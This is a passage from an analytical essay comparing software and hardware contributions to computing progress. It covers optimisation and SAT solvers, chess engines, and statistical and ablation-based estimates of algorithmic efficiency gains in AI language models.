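Another comparison of the same two versions of CPLEX, from 1991 and 2007, shows how much the method of averaging matters. Andrea Lodi compared them directly on 1,734 problems and found an average speed-up of 68, not 29,000. The time limit severely restricts the speed-up that a direct comparison can measure. If the new version solves a problem in 300 seconds, the measured speed-up can't exceed 100, however long the old version would have taken. The 1991 version solved only 15% of Lodi's problems in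 time, against 67% for the later one. Bixby mostly avoided this ceiling by comparing neighbouring versions in sequence, but each comparison covered a different set of problems, so his total may not describe the speed-up on any actual problem.

The most famous figure in this field is larger still, and comes from the optimisation expert Martin Grötschel. A production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about one minute in 2003, a 43 million-fold improvement. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000. In 2010 the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology used this example, quoted in *Algorithms vs Moore's law* (Cook, 2015), to support its claim that in many areas better algorithms had contributed vastly more than faster processors.

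*Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming* (Bixby, 2015) describes a test that seems to be the source of the 82-year figure. On the same machine, the first version of CPLEX took 29.8 days to solve a production-planning problem, and version 9 took 59.1 seconds, which is about 43,500 times faster. A computer a thousand times slower would have needed about 82 years for the first run, so the figure is an extrapolation that nobody timed directly.

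The test was sound, but a result on one problem is weak evidence about a whole field. Bixby's average improvement for linear programming over nearly the same period was a factor of 3,300, a thirteenth of the single-problem result. Sherry and Thompson add in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (2021) that linear solvers are also just one example, and that the council had no reason to assume other algorithms had improved as much.

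In *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022) compared the fastest solver from around 2001 with the fastest from 2020 on each problem, running both on the same modern desktop computer. To measure hardware gains separately, they ran an old version of CPLEX on that computer and on a Pentium III from the earlier period. The modern computer was about 20 times faster. On problems that old and new solvers could both finish within a day, algorithms had improved by a factor of 9 for linear programming and 50 for mixed-integer programming. The mixed-integer improvement amounts to 22% a year, or a doubling every three and a half years.

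That is much slower than Bixby's rate, partly because this comparison leaves out the hardest problems. No old solver could solve 149 of the 240 problems in the newest test collection within 24 hours, even on the modern computer. The new solvers took an average of 104 seconds on those 149. Koch and colleagues refused to convert this into a speed-up, since the same data can give a factor of either 37 or over 8,000, depending on the time limit and the penalty for an unsolved problem.

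They also found that more computing power does little for an old solver. Only 14 problems took the old solvers between 2 and 24 hours, so even twelve times as much computing time let them solve few additional problems. Better algorithms solved many more by avoiding most of the search.

### Logic puzzles and the time leap

The clearest four-way experiment concerns SAT solvers, which check whether a set of logical conditions can all be met at once. *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) compared three solvers from 1996 to 2003 running on a 2019 computer with three solvers from 2016 to 2019 running on a 1999 Pentium III. Each solver had 900 seconds and 512 megabytes of memory for each of 200 problems. Usable old solvers were hard to find, because the source code of one was lost and another no longer ran on any recent operating system.

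Fichte and colleagues also ran the two remaining combinations. The table gives the average number of problems that a solver finished.

| | Computer from 1999 | Computer from 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Three solvers from 1996–2003 | 53 | 80 |
| Three solvers from 2016–2019 | 94 | 191 |

New software on the old computer beat old software on the new computer by 94 problems to 80. The two groups tied at 124 when counting every problem that at least one solver in the group solved. Fichte and colleagues conclude that algorithms have mattered at least as much as hardware. But the problems came from competitions in 2009 and 2012, so the developers of the newer solvers could have tuned their programs on them.

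New hardware alone added 27 solved problems and new software alone added 41, but together they added 138, so about half of the progress appeared only when both changed. Some of this could come from the choice of problems. The test set contains many of medium difficulty and few that are very easy or very hard, so the number solved rises fastest in the middle of the range, even if the two speed-ups simply multiply.

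The results for individual solvers are better evidence that some new software depends on new machines. MapleSat19 won the field's 2019 competition and solved the most problems on the modern computer, 195. On the old one it solved only 77, while the two other new solvers solved 98 and 106. Fichte and colleagues have no firm explanation but suspect that its developers had tuned it closely to modern hardware. The oldest program, Grasp, barely benefited from twenty years of hardware progress, solving 73 problems on the old computer and 76 on the modern one.

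Software and hardware progress can also work against each other. Koch and colleagues report that recent mixed-integer algorithms shorten the search, while recent processors mainly help by exploring more branches at once. A solver that needs hardly any search gains little from the extra parallel capacity. Software gains can therefore shrink or grow on better machines, depending on the program and the machine.

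### Chess

Chess programs allow a similar test that measures playing strength instead of running time. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed about 32 times as much compute as Stockfish 13, from 2021, to play equally well. Good desktop processors from 2021 could examine 8 times as many positions per second as those from 2013. Over those eight years, software efficiency therefore doubled about five times and hardware speed three times.

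Giving the old program the full eightfold improvement in hardware closed 30% to 50% of the gap in rating points, depending on the estimate of the gap. Software accounted for the rest. The experiment did not test the reverse, running a modern program on a 1990s computer. That could give a different split between hardware and software, because a better way of choosing which moves to examine saves more work in a deep search than in a shallow one.

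Over a longer period, hardware seems to have contributed about as much as software. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, found that chess programs had gained about 50 rating points a year for four decades, and that the noisy data were consistent with hardware accounting for half of the gain. Each doubling of a program's speed adds a roughly constant number of rating points, so steady progress in chess requires exponential growth in compute, in software efficiency or in both. These results are therefore compatible with *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022), which concludes from five domains, including chess, that progress has depended on exponentially growing computing power.

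The next table converts the measured speed-ups into doubling times. The hardware figures from Koch and colleagues are for programs that use a single processor core and would be higher for programs that use many.

| Task and period | Software speed-up | Software doubling time | Hardware speed-up | Hardware doubling time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programming, 1988–2004 | 3,300× | 1.4 years | 1,600× | 1.5 years | Bixby |
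| Linear programming, 2001–2020 | 9× | 6.3 years | 20× | 4.6 years | Koch and colleagues |
| Mixed-integer programming, 1991–2007 | 29,000× | 1.1 years | not given | not given | Bixby |
| Mixed-integer programming, 2001–2020 | 50× | 3.5 years | 20× | 4.6 years | Koch and colleagues |
| Chess (Stockfish), 2013–2021 | 32× | 1.6 years | 8× | 2.7 years | *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* |

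### Surveys across many algorithms

People run such experiments mostly in fields known for rapid progress, so the results make software progress look faster than it is. Because of this bias, Grace trusts competitions more than comparisons made in hindsight, and problems chosen early more than those chosen after they had become easier. In her data on SAT competitions, solvers improved by only 5% to 15% a year, which means doubling every 5 to 14 years. Surveys that picked their SAT problems afterwards showed much faster progress.

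Grace's six domains were SAT solvers, board games, factoring large numbers, physics simulations, planning problems and machine learning. Where she had no experiment on fixed hardware, she subtracted an estimate of hardware's contribution from the total progress. Mixed-integer solvers roughly doubled in speed each year. Programs for the board game Go improved by about one stone (a unit of handicap) a year for three decades, and about half of that was due to hardware. The largest number factored grew by about 5.5 digits a year while computing power rose ten-thousand-fold, but she could not tell how much of this progress came from hardware. Overall, she estimated that gains from algorithms had been 50% to 100% as large as gains from hardware.

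Sherry and Thompson avoided choosing favourable examples by going through 57 textbooks and more than 1,100 research papers. They collected 113 families of algorithms, each consisting of all the known ways to solve one problem exactly, such as sorting a list. They compared how the number of steps grows with the size of the problem, n, in the worst case, and did not time any programs.

Suppose one method needs n² steps and a later one needs n × log₂ n. For a list of a thousand items, the first takes a million steps and the second about ten thousand, so the later method is about 100 times faster. For a million items, it is about 50,000 times faster. The value of a discovery therefore depends on how much data people want to process. In one real family of algorithms, which find the stored item most similar to a given one, the total improvement ranges from 15-fold for a hundred items to about 4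 million-fold for a hundred million.

Just under half of the families showed little or no improvement, even on large problems. Another 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year on average, typically because someone replaced a method whose number of steps grows exponentially with problem size. For the rest, whether algorithms or hardware improved faster depends on the size of the problem.

| Problem size | Yearly improvement of the median family | Families that improved faster than hardware |
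|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 6% | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 43% |

The median algorithm family overtakes hardware only for problems of about a trillion items. Unlike hardware, algorithms improved in rare, large jumps. The average family had only 1.44 improvements after its first algorithm, so a smooth trend appears only when a program combines many algorithms or a test averages over many problems, as in Bixby's work.

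Counting steps ignores fixed overhead, which can make a theoretically faster method slower in practice. Sherry and Thompson checked the effect of this overhead for the 65% of algorithm families where they could reconstruct the full number of steps, and it made almost no difference. They also left out approximate methods, which is a more serious limit for AI because neural network training is approximate.

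People usually tackle larger problems as computers get faster, so they benefit more from the algorithms they already have. A hardware stall could end this part of the gain, as it would for AI training methods that save more at larger scale.

### Slack and repeated doubling

A program can also become much faster without a new algorithm if its first version wasted most of the computer's capacity. In *There's plenty of room at the Top*, Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues (2020) argue that software, algorithms and chip design will have to supply the performance gains that smaller transistors no longer bring. In their best-known example, they rewrote a short program that multiplies two large tables of numbers and made it roughly 60,000 times faster on the same computer.

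Schardl (2023), in *Revisiting Matrix Multiplication*, gives the first steps of a classroom version with tables of 4,096 rows and columns. The original program, written in Python, a language designed for convenience, ran for almost six hours. Translating it into Java made it 9 times faster than the original, and translating it into C, a language closer to the hardware, made it 18 times faster. Reordering its three loops so that the processor reads neighbouring numbers from memory one after another increased the speedup to 118 times. Turning on optimisation in the compiler, which translates the program into machine instructions, increased it to 385 times. The program then took 55 seconds but still reached only 0.3% of the processor's peak speed. Later steps, starting with spreading the work over several cores, bring it closer to that peak.

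A factor of 60,000 is almost 16 doublings, as much as Moore's law delivers in about 32 years, but it can happen only once. Schardl's figures imply that the processor's peak is about 130,000 times the speed of the Python version. On such a machine, a program that has already gained a factor of 60,000 could double in speed about once more before needing a better algorithm or chip.

Using Python as the starting point also makes the gain look larger than most users could expect. PyPy's *Repeating a Matrix Multiplication Benchmark* (2018) describes Python as "completely unsuited" to this task and predicts that using it as the baseline will exaggerate the results. Engineers who need fast matrix multiplication have long used optimised libraries, so AI training has much less room for speedup than a beginner's program.

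Repeated doubling requires people to keep finding new ways to reduce the work, and for matrix multiplication they have found few. Quanta Magazine's *New Breakthrough Brings Matrix Multiplication Closer to Ideal* (2024) describes the theoretical gains of recent decades as fairly modest. Sherry and Thompson mention a famous algorithm from 1990 that, as far as they know, nobody has used in practice, because its fixed overhead is too high.

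In a diagram in *There's Plenty of Room at the Top*, Leiserson and colleagues list the removal of software bloat and the tailoring of programs to hardware under one heading and new algorithms under another. They expect the gains from all of these sources to be "opportunistic, uneven, and sporadic", according to the abstract, and to meet diminishing returns.

CPLEX's tenfold jump in 1998 falls somewhere between a one-time gain and repeated doubling. It used up ideas that had accumulated over thirty years, and the company could not use them again. But researchers had developed those ideas steadily, so the underlying knowledge progressed more smoothly than the product. The 22% annual improvement that Koch and colleagues measured after 2001 looks more like repeated doubling because it continued over many releases, though they report that each new idea helps a smaller share of problems.

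### Whether the new software needed the new machines

Running old and new programs on both old and new computers measures how much better the new software is. It can't show whether anyone would have invented that software without the new computers, because its developers were already using them.

The history of solvers contains examples of both kinds. In the 1960s, one of the first commercial mixed-integer programs ran on an IBM computer that could store its data only on tape. The program had to follow each branch of the search to the end before trying another, which was very inefficient. Larger machines arrived around 1970 and solved problems faster, but Bixby thinks it was perhaps more important that they let programmers try methods that had been unworkable. By contrast, an important variant of the simplex method dates from 1954 but became a general-purpose tool only around 1990. The theory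 behind the jump of 1998 had also existed for years before anyone built it into a commercial product.

Fast computers also help researchers find out which ideas work, because developers who cannot run large tests have to guess which changes to keep. Bixby's 2007 test involved 22,704 runs of up to 30,000 seconds each, or up to 22 years of computing on one machine. On computers a thousand times slower, the same runs could have taken 22,000 machine-years.

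Hardware seems to matter less for improving algorithms that people can analyse with pencil and paper. According to Sherry and Thompson, researchers improved 34% of all known algorithm families in the 1970s and a smaller share in each later decade, even though computers became much more powerful. Some algorithms had already reached their theoretical optimum, and the easiest discoveries may already have been made. Methods for training AI models are harder to analyse on paper, so this record is weak evidence about them.

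Solvers have come closest to a hardware stall. Koch and colleagues wrote that by 2020 new hardware had mostly stopped making solvers faster, because new processors offered more cores, which solvers use poorly. Solvers still improved significantly with every release. The stall was only partial, since memory had grown and developers could still buy more machines for testing. It may also have been temporary. In 2020 none of the leading solvers used graphics processors, the chips that run most AI, but *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) reports that linear programming now uses them increasingly well.

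## Statistical estimates from published AI models

Repeating the solver experiments with large language models would require training old and new designs again at full scale, which few researchers can afford. Most instead study models that others have already trained. They use each model's training compute, score on a test and release date to estimate how fast the compute needed for a fixed level of ability has fallen. This estimate covers software progress in the broad sense, with algorithms and data combined.

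Researchers can make the estimate in two ways. They can choose a score and track the least compute anyone has used to reach it. Or they can fit a formula in which a model's performance improves with both compute and time, then calculate how much extra compute would give the same improvement as a year.

### Following a fixed score

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) tracked the compute needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, the best program of 2012 at recognising objects in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They rebuilt 15 popular open-source models and found that the compute needed had fallen 44-fold by 2019, halving about every 16 months. Efficiency improved faster in translation, where a Transformer from 2017 matched a network from 2014 with 61 times less compute, a halving every six months.

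The 16-month figure is still used, for example in a scenario in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026). But Erdil and Besiroglu pointed out in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) that it depends heavily on the accuracy target chosen. An old design can reach an easy target with somewhat more compute, so a new design saves little. The old design may never reach a hard target with any amount of compute, so the saving looks enormous. They calculated that the compute needed for 60% accuracy on ImageNet, slightly below AlexNet's level, halved every 7.7 months. For 84% accuracy it halved every 5.4 months, and for 88% every three weeks.

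### Adding time to a scaling law

A fitted formula avoids the choice of a single target because it uses models of every level at once. In the formula that Erdil and Besiroglu fitted to vision models, accuracy rises along an S-shaped curve with a quantity that depends on both release year and compute. Apart from a constant, it is

α<sub>year</sub> × (year − 2012) + α<sub>compute</sub> × ln(compute)

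A second curve does the same for the number of training images. Each year adds α<sub>year</sub> to the quantity, and each doubling of compute adds α<sub>compute</sub> × ln 2. Better software is therefore worth one doubling of compute after

T = ln 2 × α<sub>compute</sub> / α<sub>year</sub>

years. The fit gave 0.154 for α<sub>compute</sub> and 0.159 for α<sub>year</sub>, so T is 0.67 years, or about eight months. Repeating the fit on random resamples of the data gave an average of nine months and an interval from 3.6 to 25 months.

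Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, applied the same idea to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They measured how well each model predicts the next piece of text in three standard collections. Their starting point was a scaling law from 2022:

L = L<sub>min</sub> + P/N<sup>p</sup> + Q/D<sup>q</sup>

L is the model's prediction error, N the number of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and D the amount of training text. L<sub>min</sub> is the error that no model can avoid. The two fractions are the errors that come from having too small a model and too little text, and P, Q, p and q are constants. The estimate then takes five steps:

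1. Assume that better software has the same effect as a larger model and more text. After t years, N parameters do the work of N × e<sup>g<sub>N</sub>t</sup>, and D units of text do the work of D × e<sup>g<sub>D</sub>t</sup>.
2. Put these quantities in place of N and D. The first fraction becomes (P/N<sup>p</sup>) × e<sup>−p g<sub>N</sub> t</sup>, and the second changes in the same way.
3. Fit the formula to the data. Differences in size between models determine p and q, and differences in date determine the products p × g<sub>N</sub> and q × g<sub>D</sub>. Dividing each product by its exponent gives the growth rates g<sub>N</sub> and g<sub>D</sub>.
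4. Turn each growth rate into a doubling time, T<sub>N</sub> = ln 2/g<sub>N</sub> and T<sub>D</sub> = ln 2/g<sub>D</sub>.
5. Combine the two. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the growth rates add up, and 1/T = 1/T<sub>N</sub> + 1/T<sub>D</sub>.

The estimated doubling time was 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3. That is a 2.7-fold saving each year, which people usually round to 3-fold. The researchers tried about 90 versions of the formula and tested each on models left out of the fit. Several did about equally well. The ten best together gave 7.8 months, with an interval from 1.5 to 17.6, so the choice of formula affects the central estimate less than it affects the width of the interval.

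The original interval means that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of 1.8 to 6.3 a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives almost the same range, 2 to 6, and attributes it to a 2024 study. But Anson Ho, who led the original study, reports in the Epoch AI essay *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) that a later calculation with updated data widened the interval to 1.5 to 64. The upper end would mean that the compute needed halves every two months.

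### The share that came from compute

Ho and colleagues (2024) also estimated how much of the improvement in language models came from software. Extrapolating their trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency, or about 14 doublings, though no pair of models in the data shows a saving anywhere near that large. Training compute grew about a million-fold over the same period, or 20 doublings. By this count, training compute supplied almost 60% of the growth in effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by software efficiency.

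They then divided the improvement in prediction itself among model size, data and software. They replaced an old model's size, data and software with those of a new one, one at a time. The credit each change gets depends on the order, so they averaged it over all possible orders, a technique from game theory called Shapley values. Larger models and more data accounted for 60% to 95% of the improvement, and better software for 5% to 40%. For instance, larger models and more data contributed 81% of the improvement between a simple network from 2012 and GPT-3.

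Erdil and Besiroglu had used the same technique on vision models and found a larger role for algorithms, which accounted for between 25% and 70% of the improvement. In both fields, software accounted for a smaller share among later models. Ho and colleagues found no sign that software progress had slowed, so they think the share most likely fell because companies began spending much more on compute.

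### Capability per parameter

*Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) measures efficiency by model size instead of training compute. It defines a model's capability density as the number of parameters a reference model would need to get the same score, divided by the number the model actually has. A model with 2 billion parameters that performs like a reference model with 6 billion has a density of 3.

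To find the size of the equivalent reference model, the researchers trained small models with 5 million to 800 million parameters and fitted a curve to show how error on test answers fell with size. Models this small mostly guess at random on hard tests, so the researchers used larger open models to relate error to test score. They could then convert a test score to an error, and that error to a number of parameters.

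Among 29 open models tested on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming, the highest density doubled every 3.3 months. MiniCPM, a 2.4-billion-parameter model released in February 2024, matched Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model, released four months earlier.

Training compute did not necessarily halve every 3.3 months, because developers can improve a small model by training it on more text. A model half the size trained on twice as much text takes the same compute to train. Density is therefore a better guide to the compute needed to run models than to the compute needed to train them.

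The trend also depends on the ability being tested. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) reports results for 100 open models on factual recall. If density for facts had doubled every 3.5 months, accuracy at a given model size should have risen by about 15 percentage points a year. It rose by less than two, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The same paper accepts that density has increased on reasoning tests. Developers have thus improved reasoning per parameter, apparently without finding a way to store more facts in each one.

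### Putting many tests on one scale

Any one benchmark is useful for only a few years, because early models fail almost every question and later models answer almost all of them correctly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by combining 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. It gives each model one number for capability and each benchmark one number for difficulty. A model is expected to score 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability, and the expected score rises along an S-curve as capability increases relative to difficulty. Because many models were scored on several of the same benchmarks, a statistical fit can place all the models on one scale, even those with no benchmark in common. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same method.

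To separate software from compute, they used the formula

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k measures how much capability additional compute brings, and b measures the quality of the software. The estimate of k comes from families of models that one developer trained with the same methods and data, so that differences within a family come from compute. Only three families had enough data, all of them versions of Meta's Llama, and k averaged 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year. Getting the same improvement from compute alone would take about 6 times as much compute each year (e<sup>0.297/0.168</sup>).

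The result is very sensitive to k. Llama 2, with a k of 0.20, gives a 4-fold saving a year, while Llama 3.1, with a k of 0.12, gives 20-fold. A lower k means that compute adds less capability, so software must have contributed more of the observed gain. With statistical error included, the estimates from the three model families range from no progress to a 50-fold saving a year. The researchers distrusted the Llama 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to exclude it.

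They also applied other methods to the same data:

- Estimating k from all models at once gave 2.7-fold. This method credits compute with some gains that came from software, so the figure is probably too low.
- A regression on compute and release date together gave 20-fold, with an interval from 7 to 40.
- Tracking the least compute used within narrow bands of capability gave a median of 10-fold. Individual bands ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold.

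Some of that range arises only because there are few models. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. A trend line through those two models alone would imply a 5<sup>12</sup>-fold (more than 200-million-fold) improvement a year.

### Catching up and moving the frontier

Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, tracked how the compute needed to reach each of many capability levels fell over time. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) reports that it fell by a median of 16-fold a year, halving about every three months. Scher forecast a fall of about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold. He gives less weight to the low capability levels, partly because few people still build or test very weak models.

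Catch-up progress, as in Scher's title, is the fall in the compute needed to match what another model can already do. Frontier progress is the contribution of better software to the most capable models when they are new. The two can differ greatly because a developer who is catching up knows that the goal is achievable, can aim at existing tests, and can train a small model on the answers of a stronger one, which is called distillation. Epoch AI points out that distillation reduces the compute needed to reach an existing level of capability but does not make a higher level reachable with the same compute.

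Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who worked on the *Rosetta Stone* paper, discussed Scher's result with him online and agreed that 3-fold a year is too low for catch-up progress. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), which compares the efficiency of different developers, also finds that technical progress has its largest effects below the frontier.

Catch-up progress determines how soon less wealthy developers can build what only the richest can build today. *The Closing Window* (2026), which cites estimates from 3-fold to 60-fold a year, warns that governments would have to keep lowering any legal limit on training compute. If hardware stalls, frontier progress determines whether the leading models keep improving. An estimate of 16-fold or 20-fold for catch-up progress therefore can't be used to forecast how fast the best models would improve on fixed hardware.

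The table gives the main estimates as the factor by which the compute needed for a fixed result falls in a year. The densing law figure is for parameters instead of compute.

| Source | What the estimate covers | Factor per year | Halving time | Range (factor per year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | AlexNet's accuracy, 2012–2019 | 1.7× | 16 months | not given |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image recognition | 2.5× | 9 months | 1.4× to 10× |
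| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Predicting text, 2012–2023 | 2.7× | 8.4 months | 1.8× to 6.3×, later 1.5× to 64× |
| Xiao and colleagues | Parameters for a fixed score | 12× | 3.3 months | not given |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | 38 benchmarks, most capable models | 6× | 4.6 months | 1× to 50× |
| MIRI, median | Catching up with earlier models | 16× | 2.9 months | not given |
| MIRI, Scher's forecast | Catching up over the following year | 20× | 2.8 months | 2× to 200× |
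| Epoch AI, best guess | All training, including post-training | 10× | 3.6 months | 2× to 50× |

Epoch AI's 10-fold figure is Ho's personal judgement, based on this literature, and he expects it to change. It draws on several of the other rows, so it isn't an additional measurement.

Some central estimates are surprisingly close. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists halving times of 8 months from the 2024 study, 6 months from a guess by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and 7½ months from an analysis of prices. But these estimates concern different activities (predicting text, training new models inside a company and serving customers cheaply), so they need not be equal even if each is correct. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) still includes the older estimates of nine months for vision and 8.4 months for language among its four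 main figures.

### What the data leave out

Developers often don't publish how much compute they used, so researchers have to leave a model out or estimate its compute, for instance from the number of chips and the length of training. Erdil and Besiroglu often assumed that chips had run at 30% of their peak speed. If a new model needs a quarter of the compute of a model from a year earlier, but researchers overestimate the older model's compute by a factor of two, they report an 8-fold improvement instead of a 4-fold one. Many such errors would average out in a large dataset, but not in a trend line through three or four models.

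The 2024 study deliberately excluded post-training, so its 3-fold saving misses the gains from teaching models to reason. Epoch AI lists an estimate of about 10-fold for the gain from the first reasoning models on some science and mathematics tests, which is a single jump rather than a yearly rate. Later studies capture part of the improvement from post-training because they use the scores of finished models. However, there is little public information on how much compute post-training takes, and any compute missing from the count looks like better software. Reasoning models also use more compute to answer each question, which a comparison of training compute ignores.

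The same thing happens with a distilled model, meaning one that learned from a larger model, because researchers usually count only the smaller model's training. Ho and colleagues (2025) excluded models they knew were distilled, and restoring them changed the estimate only from 6-fold to 5-fold. The small change is somewhat reassuring, but developers do not always disclose distillation, so the cleaned data may still include distilled models.

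Developers may also train for the tests, in which case scores rise faster than usefulness. Ho and colleagues checked this by comparing recent benchmarks that large developers report in their announcements with similar ones they leave out. Models appeared 0.12 capability units better on the reported benchmarks, roughly two to three months of progress at the frontier, but the difference was not statistically significant (p-values between 0.1 and 0.37). Such a small difference makes it unlikely that selective reporting explains most of the trend. The comparison can't rule out that developers concentrate on abilities that are easy to test, because both kinds of benchmark measure such abilities.

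### Laboratories with different software

The most serious objection is that the scaling law assumes everyone has equally good software at any given date. Its time term depends only on the calendar, so a university and a leading company are treated as equally efficient in the same year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that this assumption can bias the results in either direction, because companies choose how much compute and data to use after seeing how good their methods are.

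If the companies with the best methods also have the most data, the formula attributes their low error to the data and overestimates the exponent q. Since the yearly growth rate comes from dividing by q, the estimate of software progress will be too low. But a company whose methods are so good that it can beat its competitors with a modest amount of data has less reason to collect more. Data then look less useful than they are, q comes out too small, and the estimate of software progress is too high.

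Whitfill simulated data using the dates and dataset sizes from the 2024 study and a true improvement in data efficiency of 45% a year. The fitted estimate averaged 16.5% when the correlation between dataset size and unobserved quality was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. These numbers depend on how much quality varies between laboratories, which he had to assume.

Whitfill also found a sign that the real estimate is too high. In experiments that keep the software fixed and vary the amount of text, q is about 0.37, whereas Ho and colleagues (2024) obtained about 0.04. Using the experimental value would make the growth rate about nine times smaller. Whitfill made this calculation only for data. If the same correction applied to compute efficiency as a whole, the yearly gain would fall from 2.7-fold to about 12%, and the halving time would rise from 8.4 months to more than six years. Software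 would then be improving more slowly than hardware.

Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument because the two values of q could differ for many reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the difference to the sizes of the models in their data. In his essay for Epoch AI, Ho nevertheless says the objection could be "quite a devastating rebuttal".

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* estimates that the compute needed for the same capability differs by a factor of up to 61 between developers, while the gain shared by all developers over the whole period was 7.5-fold. The spread between developers is therefore larger than the trend the formula is meant to measure, which is when Whitfill's bias can matter most. Models from the same developer also vary considerably.

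The *Rosetta Stone* method is less exposed to this bias because software is nearly constant within one Llama family, so its quality can't be confused with the effect of compute when estimating k. The method gave 6-fold a year, whereas the ordinary regression on the same data gave 20-fold, which is about 1.7 times the exponential growth rate. The difference is in the direction Whitfill suspected but far smaller than a factor of nine. It is also weak evidence, because it comes from twelve models by one company and the Llama 3.1 family alone supports the higher figure. Some bias remains because the models at the frontier still come from whichever laboratories combined good software with large budgets in a given year.

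### What a fixed amount of compute would still yield

Comparing two models trained with equal compute avoids relying on a scaling law or a trend across many laboratories. Epoch AI compares GPT-3, from 2020, with gpt-oss-20b, a small open model that OpenAI released in 2025. The newer model used about as much training compute but does far better on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Using the relationship between compute and MMLU scores among GPT models, Epoch AI estimates that the improvement is equivalent to increasing training compute 2-fold to 5-fold a year. This is only one pair of models and one test, and developers have had years to optimize for that test. Even so, Whitfill's correction would leave less than a doubling in efficiency over five years, which is hard to reconcile with this improvement.

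It is therefore reasonable to conclude that software progress is several-fold a year for capabilities that benchmarks measure and that other models have already reached. The evidence doesn't let us choose confidently between 3-fold and 10-fold, and the choice affects estimates of r, the returns to research effort. Epoch AI notes that estimates such as Forethought's assumed 3-fold progress. If r is calculated as a simple ratio of growth rates, moving from 3-fold to 10-fold roughly doubles it. But if part of the 10-fold gain came from growing compute rather than research effort, r should be lower than this doubled value.

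Ho and colleagues (2025) measured progress in units of capability and found that the best models improved by 0.55 units a year. They estimate that better software would still add about 0.3 units a year if training compute were held fixed. The fivefold yearly growth in compute accounts for roughly the rest (0.168 × ln 5 ≈ 0.27). On these figures, a halt in the growth of training compute would slow the frontier by a little less than half. But the contribution of software alone could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5 units a year, so the frontier might keep as little as a fifth of its speed or nearly all of it.

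Other data suggest a larger loss. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* attributes progress at the frontier mainly to compute. In its data, compute grew almost 5,000-fold, or 12.3 doublings, while the shared gain from software was 7.5-fold, or 2.9 doublings. Software therefore supplied about a fifth of the total doublings. The estimates differ partly because the studies attribute different amounts of capability to compute, and the same uncertainty makes the ranges for the yearly rates so wide.

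All of these calculations also assume that a software improvement saves the same fraction of compute at every scale. Ho and colleagues wanted to test this in 2025 by comparing progress at large and small compute budgets, but they had too few models. According to the 2024 study, recent methods may bring little benefit in much smaller models. If some of the measured gains depended on growing scale, progress on fixed hardware would be slower than 0.3 units a year.

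## Ablation experiments: what software gains consist of

Epoch AI points out that the designs of GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 do not look very different. Both are Transformers, and most of the changes between them are refinements. Yet if software improves tenfold a year, the six years or so between them would have made DeepSeek-V3 about a million times more efficient, and engineers should be able to say which changes produced that gain.

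Ablation experiments measure how much such changes matter. Researchers train a model, train it again with one component removed or replaced by an older version, and compare how much compute the two models need to reach the same result. Because the same people train both models on the same data, differences between laboratories cannot distort the comparison. These experiments use small models, so applying their results to large ones requires extrapolation.

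### Replacing one component at a time

The most detailed experiments appear in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which Hans Gundlach and colleagues, mostly at MIT, first published in November 2025 and have since revised. They wanted to explain the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated for language models between 2012 and 2023. They started with a modern Transformer with only 3.6 million parameters, which takes roughly 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP to train. They replaced its components with older versions one at a time, retuned the learning rate (how strongly each training step changes the model) and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same prediction error.

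| Component | Older version | Newer version | Saving in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of normalisation, a step that keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range | after each block | before each block | 1.87× |
| Method of normalisation | LayerNorm | RMSNorm | 1.09× |
| Optimiser, the rule for adjusting parameters | SGD | AdamW | 1.67× |
| Encoding of word order | sinusoidal | rotary | 1.44× |
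| Activation function, the formula applied inside each artificial neuron | GeLU | SwiGLU | 1.17× |
| Schedule for lowering the learning rate | inverse square root | cosine | under 1.05× |

None of these changes halved the compute. The papers that first proposed such techniques usually reported larger gains than later comparisons found.

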